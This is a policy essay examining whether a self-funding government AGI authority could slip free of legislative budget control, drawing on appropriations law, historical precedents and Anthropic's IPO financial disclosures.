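# Whether a state AGI project that earns its own revenue could escape legislative control

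## What it means for a state project to fund itself

Governments pay for most of what they do with money that a legislature approves, usually a year at a time. Some public bodies instead fund themselves by selling something, such as electricity or the use of a bridge. A public authority set up by law to develop artificial general intelligence could do the same by selling companies the use of its models and keeping the income. If that income covered its costs after some years, the authority could stop asking for an annual vote. The legislature may then find it hard to steer or stop the authority, and it is not obvious who else could.

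There is no settled test for artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) uses the term for AI that matches or exceeds human capabilities in all cognitive areas, which is close to common usage. The authority mostly sells model access, meaning paid use of an AI model that stays on its owner's computers. Customers send in a question or document and get back an answer, but they never hold a copy of the model, so the owner can charge for each use and cut anyone off. Training and running the model requires compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. Training takes a large amount up front, and every customer request takes a little more. An authority with spare compute could also rent it out.

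### Who is building one

No government has publicly said that it runs a centralised AGI project. In the United States, private companies do the work, and officials say they want to keep it that way. In November 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force on "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI. Attorney General Todd Blanche said then that development "will continue to be powered by American innovators", according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The White House's own Super Intelligence Force, which the Associated Press covered in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), consults companies and the public and does not build models. Industry currently provides compute to the state. Developers have promised $2.4 billion of it to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for AI in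 science, according to an opinion column, Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026). A secret project remains possible. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control over frontier AI, finds "no single centre of control" and identifies defence and intelligence systems as the least likely to leave a public record.

The existing company closest to a self-funding state AGI project is Saudi Arabia's Humain, a state-controlled company that sells computing power and builds models, including an Arabic-language one. It has customers and revenue plans, but no mandate to build AGI for the state.

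Even so, people have been writing about the scenario for years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project* that "some form of government AGI project" would exist by 2027 or 2028. In 2024 a congressional commission on China called for an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb, as Tong reported in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that a national project that pooled American compute might command the equivalent of about 27 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, treat a "US National Project" as one of four futures for AI and rate its risk of bad lock-in, such as a lasting authoritarian regime, as high.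 They would prefer governments to jointly build the means to halt dangerous AI development.

By the autumn of 2026 the idea had also become a political demand. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) argues that a technology this dangerous cannot stay in the hands of oligarchs. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* cites the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company that Congress created in the 1930s, as a precedent for public management of compute, electricity and data. The precedent includes a financing model, since the authority pays for its power business out of electricity sales. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes such calls, which it says every major technological revolution eventually provokes. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would create a federal AI department and permanently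 ban superintelligence, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, so it would leave the state with a regulator and no project of its own.

### How a legislature controls through money

The power of the purse is a legislature's control over government through its control of taxing, borrowing and spending. Legislatures control spending through appropriations, which are laws that permit a government body to spend public money for a stated purpose. The US Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law". Chafetz (2020) explains in *Protecting Congress's Power of the Purse and the Rule of Law*, his testimony to a House committee, that the Treasury Secretary therefore may not pay out any money without pointing to a law that authorises it.

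Congress can also attach conditions, called riders, to the money it provides. A rider might forbid an AGI project to spend any of its funding for the year on models for domestic surveillance. Congress also controls borrowing. *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* (Stiff, 2020) explains that permission to borrow is one form of "budget authority", the power to commit the government to payments, which an agency can get only from federal law. Congress can set a legal limit on an agency's outstanding debt and make the agency come back for permission to borrow more when it reaches that limit.

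Stiff points out that while many legislatures have had some access to public money, Congress has exclusive access. A legislature and an executive could instead each control their own revenue, and England had only recently abandoned such a system when Americans wrote their constitution. A public body that lives on its sales brings back a little of that system, which is why US law makes agencies hand most receipts to the Treasury unless a statute lets them keep the money.

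Before 1688 English kings had hereditary revenues that they could spend with little interference. After Parliament overthrew James II, it took away nearly all the Crown's lifelong and permanent income and largely replaced it with annual grants. Chafetz quotes the historian G. M. Trevelyan, who wrote that the Commons left the Crown "altogether unable to pay its way without an annual meeting of Parliament". In France, the national assembly, the Estates General, had granted the kings permanent sources of revenue, and the Bourbon kings did not call it between 1614 and 1789.

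A state project funds itself when it pays its costs from its earnings or from borrowing against them. When an American agency depends on yearly appropriations, either chamber of Congress can cut it off by declining to pass the money. When a permanent statute lets an authority spend its own income, the authority keeps running unless Congress acts. To stop it, both chambers must pass a new law, and the president must sign that law or two-thirds of each chamber must override the veto. Congress keeps the legal power to end the project in both cases, but self-financing shifts the burden of acting from the project's supporters to its opponents, who will find it very hard to stop a project the president likes.

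### Protection or escape

Some people would want the project to fund itself because it would then not depend on an annual vote. They worry about capture, meaning control of a public body by one person, party or interest for ends other than its legal purpose. Each year, a majority party could make the next year's money depend on the project's hiring its friends or dropping safety research the party finds inconvenient. A president can also apply pressure by refusing to release money. Richard Nixon did this to programmes he disliked, often enough that Congress put tight controls on the practice in 1974. An authority that pays its staff from sales is less exposed to both kinds of pressure, provided the president's budget office has no control over its account. It can also plan several years ahead, which matters because data centres take years to build.

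Those who want the legislature to fund the project hope to keep it accountable, so that elected bodies, courts and auditors can learn what it does and correct or stop it. James Madison called the power of the purse "the most complete and effectual weapon" that a constitution could give the people's representatives. The framers of the US Constitution put the strictest limit on army funding. Congress may not appropriate money for the army for more than two years at a time, so that voters who feared an oppressive military could elect a new House and defund it. Someone who thinks an AGI project could become as dangerous as an army will find it odd to fund it for longer periods, or to let it operate without appropriations at all. Lawfare, a legal and security publication, has published a version of this objection, which is that democracy depends on spreading power out and secretive, centralised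 AGI development would concentrate it.

Annual appropriations are a somewhat weaker control than the constitutional text suggests, so a project that funded itself would escape less control than it might appear. Chafetz complains that when the executive's own lawyers judge a rider unconstitutional, the administration feels free to spend the money and ignore the condition, and that Congress does not use its budget powers as well as it might. Self-funding also gives limited protection from a hostile president, who could still influence the project in other ways, chiefly by hiring and firing. The choice between annual appropriations and self-funding depends on whether a bad legislature or a bad executive is the greater danger to an AGI project, and on whether the funding arrangement would actually protect the project from that danger. The second question depends on institutional detail, which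 general arguments about independence tend to skip.

### Independent of whom

Before the American Revolution, colonial assemblies paid royal officials, and withheld or cut their salaries when displeased. The British government responded by paying some judges out of imperial revenues. This freed the judges from the assemblies but put them under the Crown's control, and in the Declaration of Independence the colonists charged the King with making judges "dependent on his Will alone".

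An AGI authority with its own income may be independent of some institutions but not others. It might be independent of the legislature but wholly obedient to the president. It might be free of both and still answer to its lenders, who can demand a bond covenant, a promise enforceable in court that limits what the borrower or its government may do later. It might also depend on a few large customers. If the largest is the defence department, Congress still votes indirectly on much of the authority's income through the defence budget. Courts can intervene only if somebody has the right to sue.

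Four questions sort out most of this for any public body that earns money:

- **Where does the cash sit?** Money in the Treasury, in an account of the body's own at a commercial bank, or abroad is within reach of quite different people.
- **Who approves spending?** It may be the legislature each year, a board, a minister, or the chief executive alone.
- **Who approves borrowing?** A body that covers its bills but must ask before it borrows is still on a lead.
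- **Who appoints and removes the managers?** Whoever can dismiss the director can usually decide how the director spends.

Two hypothetical AGI authorities each sell $20 billion of model access a year. The first keeps its income in a Treasury account, spends it under limits that Congress sets, can borrow up to a ceiling, and has a board whose members serve fixed, overlapping terms and can be removed only for misconduct. The second keeps its income in a commercial bank, spends and borrows on its director's signature, and has a director whom the president can dismiss at any time. The income gives the first authority some protection from both Congress and the president. The second has fewer restrictions, but a president who replaces its director gains control of $20 billion a year that Congress never appropriated.

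Existing proposals for a state project focus mostly on the people in charge. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development, would have Congress create a board of technical experts with binding authority over key decisions, such as whether to train a new model, and would plan in advance for "internal power grabs". She also notes that the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, might, read literally, allow the executive to centralise development alone, though lawyers dispute how far that would work without Congress or the courts. If it did work, Congress might have no say in the project's design, and the annual funding vote would be its main remaining means of control. Income from sales could then matter more than it would in a project that Congress had designed.

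### Paying the bills and paying for growth

A state project can fund itself in two very different senses. Operating self-sufficiency means it earns enough to cover its running costs, but not necessarily new construction or the next generation of models. Capital self-sufficiency means it can pay for new investment from earnings, or from borrowing that needs no further legislative consent.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an authority sells $20 billion of access a year and spends $14 billion on electricity, staff, security and customer service. The $6 billion surplus makes it operationally self-sufficient, so it can keep running without an appropriation. It then wants to build a new data centre and train a new model, which together cost $30 billion. The law caps its debt at $15 billion and it already owes $5 billion, so it can borrow another $10 billion. With this year's surplus, that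 gives it $16 billion. The remaining $14 billion has to come from an appropriation or a higher debt ceiling, and the legislature would have to approve either one.

The project could save the $30 billion instead of borrowing it. With a surplus of $6 billion a year, that would take five years, during which customers may well leave for newer models. If replacing worn-out or outdated chips takes $4 billion of the surplus each year, the wait becomes fifteen years. A legislature that controls only the borrowing ceiling may therefore have more power over an AI project than one might guess, though raising the ceiling to $60 billion would remove most of that power.

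Humain faces a version of this problem. It aims for 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030. EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026) describes its plan to sign up customers and use their contracts to attract debt and outside equity, so that it relies less on its shareholders. Hancock's *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (2026) reported that Humain was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and that securing customers could be a challenge. One customer, the cloud company Nebius, has since signed a preliminary framework for up to 50 megawatts at a planned campus, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026).

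Most of Humain's money still comes from the state. The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, owns 51% of the company. The state oil company Aramco bought the other 49% in November 2026 and put in $2.6 billion. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* reports loans of up to $667 million from the National Infrastructure Fund for chips and power equipment. Jesse Marks, a consultant, told EnterpriseAM that, on a cautious reading, the Aramco deal shifts financial risk between state-controlled institutions without proving that the business works. Saudi Arabia has no elected legislature, so Humain's sales could not free the company from one. They could make Humain less dependent on its two state owners, but those owners would still control it.

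## Whether sales of AI access could pay for an AGI project

No government yet sells access to a leading AI model on a scale that would show whether sales could pay for an AGI project, so the best evidence comes from companies that sell such access. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is the most useful example because it had to disclose its finances before listing on the stock market. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that US law requires before a company first sells shares to the public, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October. It updated the figures on 2 and 10 November, and its shares began trading on 19 November.

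The results for 2024 and 2025 deserve more trust than those for 2026, because the SEC requires an independent auditor to check a company's annual statements but accepts unaudited statements for part of a year. "Adjusted" profits are Anthropic's own measure and leave out some real costs. The totals for future spending come from different versions of the prospectus, and some are journalists' own sums.

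### Anthropic's income and costs

Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. In the first nine months of 2026 it took in $33.24 billion. Most customers pay based on how much they use.

Compute is the largest cost. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute in 2025, far more than the company earned, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026). It made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026. It then lost $567 million in the third, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of computing capacity that it bought on short-term contracts, at much higher prices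 than it pays on its long-term ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*.

In the table below, the first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second quarter.

| Billions of dollars | 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 | Jul–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.6 | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 7.3 | 3.3 | 5.6 | about 10 |
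| Operating result | −8.1 | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Compute as a share of revenue | 160% | 71% | 48% | 59% |

Selling access is very profitable before research costs. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculated that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of running the models for customers, and 66 cents after also subtracting marketing and fees to companies that resell Claude. Research uses up most of what remains. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute in those six months went to training, research and internal use of Claude.

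A state project's prospects are better than the small operating losses suggest. Anthropic rents its chips, so its running costs already include the rent for training its next model, and it roughly breaks even after paying for both the service and the research. An authority in the same position would more than achieve operating self-sufficiency, provided that its models were as good as Anthropic's and customers were as keen to buy them.

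Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion for the nine months matters little here because about $94.3 billion of it was an accounting charge, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) explains. Anthropic had borrowed through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can turn into shares. When the company's value rose, the notes became a larger liability on paper, but no cash left the company.

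*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts Anthropic's adjusted operating income for the first half at $1.62 billion, or 10% of revenue. Under ordinary accounting rules, the company lost $693 million. The adjusted figure leaves out several costs, including the shares Anthropic gives its staff as pay. For the third quarter, the adjusted margin was about 15% and the ordinary margin was minus 3%. A government authority has no shares to give, so it would have to replace them with cash or persuade researchers to work for much less. The ordinary margin is therefore probably the better guide to what it would earn.

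Cash flow is a third measure, and the most favourable one. Tully reports that Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, and that it spent only $482 million on property and equipment. The AI blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held almost $132 billion of it. On those figures, it used less than $10 billion of outside money to reach an operating profit. The up-front cost of a state project looks surprisingly small by this measure only because other companies had paid for the data centres.

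### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic gets its computing power through multiyear contracts. Published totals for these contracts range from about $266 billion to about $900 billion, mostly because they count different things.

The lowest figure, $265.6 billion, covers minimum purchases that Anthropic had agreed to by the end of June, and Tom's Hardware notes that it excludes equipment leases. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports $321.4 billion of such leases that Anthropic had signed by the same date but that had not yet started.

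The middle figures mix purchases and leases. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters story from September, cites a confidential draft in which Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion with six partners over a decade. Anthropic must pay about 80% of that whether or not it uses the capacity. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* reports Fortune's count of $542 billion to $567 billion, the sum of $417 billion in agreements and an estimate for capacity due between 2028 and 2031.

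Tom's Hardware added up every deal named in the October filing and got a total of $782 billion to $807 billion. Some of the amounts are minimums, some are maximums and some are estimates. MarketWatch also arrived at $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns against treating such a figure as fixed liabilities.

Anthropic's own total for committed purchases and leases, which run as far as 2045, was $895.4 billion on 2 November and $900.9 billion on 10 November. About $213.8 billion of the earlier total is subject to cancellation rights or to conditions such as financing and regulatory approval, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). That leaves roughly $680 billion that Anthropic could not easily cancel. The total excludes arrangements with no fixed sum, under which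 Anthropic might pay another $150 billion to $175 billion, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*.

The timing of Anthropic's compute payments matters more than their total. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion in all before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The first year's payments exceed its current annual revenue, which is about $68 billion if the third quarter's revenue is multiplied by four. Payments through 2030 average about $106 billion a year, so to keep compute at the third quarter's 59% of revenue, Anthropic would need to earn roughly $180 billion a year on average, more than two and a half times its present rate.

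A minimum-spend contract leaves the buyer little room to change its plans. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains that Anthropic must pay the difference if it buys less, and can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract. Anthropic's deal with Elon Musk's SpaceX could cost it up to $120.5 billion, but it can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

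Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company must arrange computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will bring. If it buys too little, customers go to competitors, and if it buys too much, it may not be able to pay. He said that Anthropic therefore plans for low growth, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. It bought too little in 2026 and had to pay extra for short contracts. A public authority would face the same choice, and a project that could sign contracts only for the coming year would always pay those higher prices.

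Long leases also substitute for debt. Suppliers borrow to build the data centres, and banks lend to them because Anthropic has promised to pay rent. A state authority with a legal limit on its borrowing could use leases in the same way, so a legislature that capped its bonds but not its leases would do little to limit its financing.

### OpenAI's thinner record

Outsiders know much less about OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. OpenAI has filed confidentially for a share sale, so it has no public prospectus to compare with Anthropic's. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut* reports that nobody expects OpenAI to list before 2027. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would end 2025 with $20 billion in annualised revenue. Annualised figures scale up a short recent period, so they overstate a growing company's actual revenue for the year.

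In December 2025, Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* reported that OpenAI forecast a $74 billion operating loss for 2028. That was about three-quarters of its expected revenue for the year, which implies sales of roughly $100 billion. OpenAI also had about $1.4 trillion of cloud commitments at the time. An operating loss is not quite the same as cash burned, because some costs are paid in shares, but a forecast loss this large means that OpenAI expected investors to keep covering much of its spending for years.

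The forecast is old for this industry. In the same article, Anthropic expected to become profitable in 2028, but it had a profitable quarter in 2026. Still, the two companies sell much the same product, and OpenAI planned for huge losses because it intended to spend far more on growth. A state project that aimed to stay ahead of everyone would also be choosing to spend heavily on growth, and its managers could run a loss at almost any level of sales.

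### Repaying a $50 billion data-centre programme

A state authority that earned what Anthropic earns would need nearly seven years to pay for $50 billion of data centres from its surplus, before any interest. Before the November amendments, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted margin of 11%. At that rate, it would earn about $67 billion a year in revenue and keep about $7.4 billion.

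Anthropic's amended filing was more favorable, with $16.96 billion of revenue and a margin of about 15%. On those figures, the authority's surplus would be about $10.2 billion a year, and the wait for repayment would be just under five years. On the ordinary margin of minus 3%, there would be no surplus and the authority would never repay anything.

The next table starts from the amended revenue, about $68 billion in the first year, and shows how many years the surplus would take to add up to $50 billion.

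| Margin | Revenue falls 10% a year | Revenue stays flat | Revenue grows 25% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | never | 14.7 | 6.9 |
| 11% | 10.5 | 6.7 | 4.4 |
| 15% | 6.4 | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| 25% | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |

The column for falling revenue is too optimistic because it assumes that costs fall in step with sales, which is not how most of Anthropic's compute contracts work. If revenue dropped by 10% and costs stayed the same, an 11% margin would shrink to about 1%, and a surplus of $7.5 billion would fall to $0.7 billion. An extra 10% of sales at the same costs would nearly double the surplus. An authority with fixed costs could therefore look comfortably self-financing one year and need a rescue the next.

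With a steady surplus of $7.4 billion a year, an AGI project would need about 8 years to repay a $50 billion loan at 4% interest, 11 years at 9% and 17 years at 13%.

Chips also go out of date. Tully puts chips and other computing gear at about 80% of the cost of a data centre, which would be $40 billion of this programme. Anthropic leases its Broadcom chips for five years, which is a rough guide to how long they stay worth having. If the authority needed seven years to pay for equipment that was out of date after five, it would have to borrow for the next set before it had paid off the last. It could keep operating but would never become capital self-sufficient.

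A $50 billion programme is modest, since Anthropic has contracted to pay more than that in the next year alone. Anthropic can meet those payments because of its investors. It raised about $79.4 billion for itself in its share sale, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and another $26 billion privately from business partners. A public authority without shareholders would have to get that money from the legislature or from lenders. So even a project that later funded itself from sales would probably need the legislature to approve a very large sum at the start, and that vote may be the legislature's best chance to set conditions.

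### Where a state would have the advantage

A government could give its project a monopoly through a law that forbids private companies to sell the most capable models or merges the companies into the authority. Anthropic, which has competitors, cut the cost of a task by about 40% on one new model and the cost of typical workloads by about 25% on another in September 2026. It said that each cut combined a lower price with better efficiency and preserved its margins. A monopolist could have kept the old prices and taken the savings as rent, meaning income far above the cost of production. Demand might allow this, since Anthropic says that customers consistently want more than it has the compute to supply.

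A government can also borrow cheaply, since lenders expect taxpayers to cover its debts. Anthropic's bonds, by contrast, are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and thezvi puts the yield on its junior debt at around 8.5%. Anthropic may also issue up to $42 billion of notes to the chip company Broadcom at a higher standard rate of 9%, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. On a single $63 billion deal, Broadcom had to promise lenders up to about $43 billion in case Anthropic stopped paying.

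If a state project paid 4% instead of 9% on $50 billion of financing, it would save $2.5 billion a year, a third of the surplus in the 11% example. This is the state's clearest advantage, but it makes the project less independent, because the low rate depends on the government's credit and a US legislature would normally limit how much the project could borrow on that credit.

A government can order its own departments to buy from the authority. That would guarantee some sales and save on marketing, but the legislature would still control that income through the departments' budgets.

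### Why a state might sell less

Even with a legal monopoly at home, the authority would face competition from developers abroad and from open-weight models that people already have, whose published parameters anyone can download and run. A customer with a good enough open model pays only for the compute, which limits what the authority could charge for routine work such as summarising documents. It could keep prices high only for tasks where its own model was clearly better, and it would have to keep paying for training to maintain that lead.

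Selling access can also help rivals catch up through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic earns some revenue from customers who do this and is trying to limit the practice, though Anthropic has not disclosed how much it earns this way. A state authority that wanted to keep its lead would have to turn away some paying customers.

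Some foreign customers would also refuse to buy from a state project, and some governments would probably forbid it. A French bank that uses Claude today sends its documents to an American company, but under a state project it would send them to the American government. No company's accounts can show how much revenue the project would lose this way, but the losses would be greatest among banks, defence firms and ministries, which have the money to buy a lot and the most confidential information to protect.

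Secrecy would cut income further. In November 2026 Anthropic released two variants of one model, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and made Mythos available only to organisations it had vetted for work in cybersecurity and biomedicine. A project with military purposes would withhold more from sale. In the extreme case it would spend most of its money on a system it could not sell, and fund itself by selling an older one.

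These accounts suggest problems for a state beyond costs, because Anthropic's revenue is also fragile in ways that a new seller would share. Five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. In the first half of the year, 48% came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also supply its computing power and develop rival models. An authority that sold through those companies would depend on firms that its own government regulates and that could lobby the legislature against it.

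### What a safety pause would cost

An authority funded by sales loses money when it stops selling a model, which is sometimes the safe course, for example when customers have found a way to make the model help with cyberattacks. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that Anthropic's bills are fixed while its customers can leave at any time.

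If an authority with Anthropic's third-quarter figures halted all sales for three months, it would lose $17 billion of revenue. Even if it saved everything it normally spends on serving customers, marketing and resellers' fees, it would be about $11 billion worse off, more than its adjusted surplus for the whole year. The loss would actually be greater, because it would still have to pay most of its compute bill.

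Few pauses would be that drastic. More often, managers would have to decide whether to delay a new model for a few months of testing while the old one stayed on sale. A delay would reduce revenue more gradually, as customers moved to better products. Anthropic's growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and thezvi attributes much of the slowdown to a period when its models compared poorly with OpenAI's. He may be wrong, but managers who agree with him will be reluctant to delay a release.

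Pausing training, by contrast, does not stop sales, and the authority could use the idle chips to serve more customers. While demand exceeds supply, that would raise income for a time. Dependence on revenue therefore gives the authority a much stronger reason to avoid withdrawing a model or delaying its release than to avoid a short pause in training. But a pause also becomes costly once rivals pull ahead.

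Loan terms can add to the pressure to keep selling. If Anthropic misses revenue conditions in its agreement with Broadcom, the interest rate on the notes rises from 9% to 13%. Amazon has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $15 billion in instalments, each available only if Anthropic reaches a set amount of computing capacity. A state authority that signed similar terms would have a contractual reason to keep selling, even if its safety staff advised against it.

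After the share sale, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary over safety and wrote, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." He argued that the new money made this easier. Anthropic's governance gives him some support. Its seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, a trust with no financial stake elects four of the seven directors, and outside shareholders cannot outvote either. But Anthropic still has to pay its bills, whoever controls the board. In September Amodei had called for slower progress in AI, but thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does.

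A state monopoly would not lose domestic customers to a rival during a pause in sales, but it would still owe its suppliers. The legislature could cover the bills until sales resumed. That would remove much of the financial pressure, but the project would again have to ask the legislature for money.

The other protection is a large reserve. With the proceeds of the share sale, Anthropic has about $237 billion, which would cover roughly two years of contracted compute payments without any sales, but not salaries as well. A state project with that much saved could afford to withdraw a dangerous model, but it could also ignore a legislature that wanted it to stop.

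## When US agencies may spend what they earn

A US agency could not build up a reserve like Anthropic's from sales unless an act of Congress let it keep the money. Suppose one of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories trains a good model and sells $100 million of access in a year. Serving customers costs the laboratory $40 million, mostly for chips and electricity. Congress also gives it $1 billion a year for energy research. The dollar figures are invented.

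### Where the $100 million goes

Under the Miscellaneous Receipts Act, now 31 U.S.C. 3302(b), any official or agent who receives money for the government must deposit it in the Treasury "as soon as practicable without deduction for any charge or claim". Officials normally have three days, according to Stiff. The laboratory must therefore deposit the whole $100 million without first deducting the $40 million it spent on its customers. An official who withholds the money can lose his job, and Stiff thinks the government might be able to recover the sum from his salary or savings.

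So selling access loses the laboratory money, since it spends $40 million of its research budget on customers and gets nothing back. The laboratory may also have broken the Purpose Statute, which lets an agency spend an appropriation only on what Congress provided it for. Congress provided the $1 billion for energy research, and a commercial AI service is hard to describe as energy research.

Before Congress passed the receipts rule in 1849, agencies routinely paid their expenses out of what they collected. In 1845 customs agents sent the Treasury only 85% of the import duties and kept the rest, which was more than a tenth of federal revenue in a typical year. Some supporters of the rule wanted the public to see what the government really cost, and others wanted to prevent fraud.

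The rule matters because the constitutional ban on unappropriated spending covers only money in the Treasury. In 1875 the Supreme Court let a pardoned man named Osborn recover the proceeds of his forfeited property without an appropriation, since the money had never reached the Treasury. Stiff knows of no case in which the court has held that the Constitution requires agencies to deposit what they receive. The legal scholar Kate Stith has argued that "Treasury" in the Constitution should mean all money that belongs to the United States, wherever it is held. Unless the courts adopt her view, Congress could let an AGI project deposit its income outside the Treasury and spend it without an appropriation.

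The laboratory might also try to spend money before it arrives, for example by ordering $60 million of chips against contracts its customers have signed for next year. The Antideficiency Act forbids this. Officials may not commit the government to pay more than Congress has provided, or commit it before Congress has provided anything, and a customer's promise does not count as money from Congress. Knowingly breaking the act is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, although there is no known conviction.

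The same act would rule out long compute contracts like Anthropic's for an agency that lives on one-year appropriations, unless another law allowed them.

### Letting someone else hold the money

An agency needs a statute to add to its appropriation from an outside source, which is called augmentation. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has applied this rule to some inventive arrangements, and a government laboratory with a popular AI model might well try a similar one.

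The laboratory could, for example, ask a customer to pay its electricity supplier instead of paying the laboratory. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates some financial markets, once had its landlords pay some of its bills this way. GAO found in 2017 that the commission had broken the receipts law, even though it never received the money.

The laboratory could also cut a customer's bill in return for a payment into a trust that the laboratory controls. The Federal Aviation Administration waived some airline fees in return for payments into a trust that the agency controlled, to fund more buses to Dulles airport. A federal appeals court called this an "end-run around normal appropriation channels" that had added $3 million to the agency's budget.

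The closest precedent involves the Energy Department itself. In 2004 it wanted to sell clean uranium to pay for decontamination work, but it later admitted that it could not legally have kept the proceeds. Instead, it transferred the uranium to a company, the United States Enrichment Corporation, which sold it and spent the proceeds on the work. GAO concluded in 2006 that the department had circumvented the receipts act, because the company was its sales agent and the department controlled what happened to the money.

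GAO would probably also object if a contractor sold access to the model and kept the income, but the department decided how the contractor spent it. Someone would surely propose this arrangement, because contractors run all but one of the department's laboratories.

Regulators cannot raise money for the laboratory either. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission once proposed to reduce a company's penalty if the company gave money to an educational institution. GAO disapproved because the institution had nothing to do with the offence. A regulator presumably could not reduce an AI company's fine in exchange for free compute for an unrelated laboratory.

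### Charging a fee is not the same as keeping it

Agencies have a general power under 31 U.S.C. 9701 to charge a fee for a service or thing of value. The fee must be fair and take account of what the service costs the government, what it is worth to the customer, and the public interest. In 1974 the Supreme Court read this power narrowly, so that agencies could not turn fees into taxes, which only Congress may levy.

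The fee could still include a profit. Under the White House budget office's rules, an agency should generally charge the market price when it sells something as a business would. The laboratory might therefore lawfully charge $100 million for a service that costs it $40 million. But it would have to hand over the full $100 million, because section 9701 does not authorize it to spend the fee.

An agency needs a separate law to let it spend what it earns. Immigration fees, for example, go into their own account, and a statute makes them "available until expended" for handling immigration cases. A self-financing AGI project would need that wording, or something like it, in its founding law. If the law only let the project "charge reasonable fees," the money would go to the Treasury.

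### Laws that let an agency keep its income

Congress can make an exception to the receipts act by passing a more specific law. For years, the Energy Department's annual appropriation for administration has included a small exception that lets the department keep certain miscellaneous revenues. The same clause reduces the appropriation as those revenues come in, so they don't increase the total the department can spend.

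A revolving fund would suit the laboratory much better. The law that sets up such a fund lets an agency keep its sales income and spend it on the activity that earned it. If the laboratory had one, the $100 million would go into a Treasury account in the fund's name. The laboratory would spend $40 million on serving customers and could carry the other $60 million into the next year to help train a new model.

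The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal seller of electricity in the Pacific Northwest, runs on such a fund. Congress does not need to vote on the money again, because the Supreme Court held in 2024 that a standing law naming a source of money and a purpose counts as an appropriation. But the cash stays in the Treasury, and Congress can cap yearly spending from the fund or take back part of the balance.

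A working capital fund is a revolving fund that mostly sells to other parts of the same department. The Energy Department has one for shared administrative services, but the law authorizing it would not allow the department to use it to sell AI to banks.

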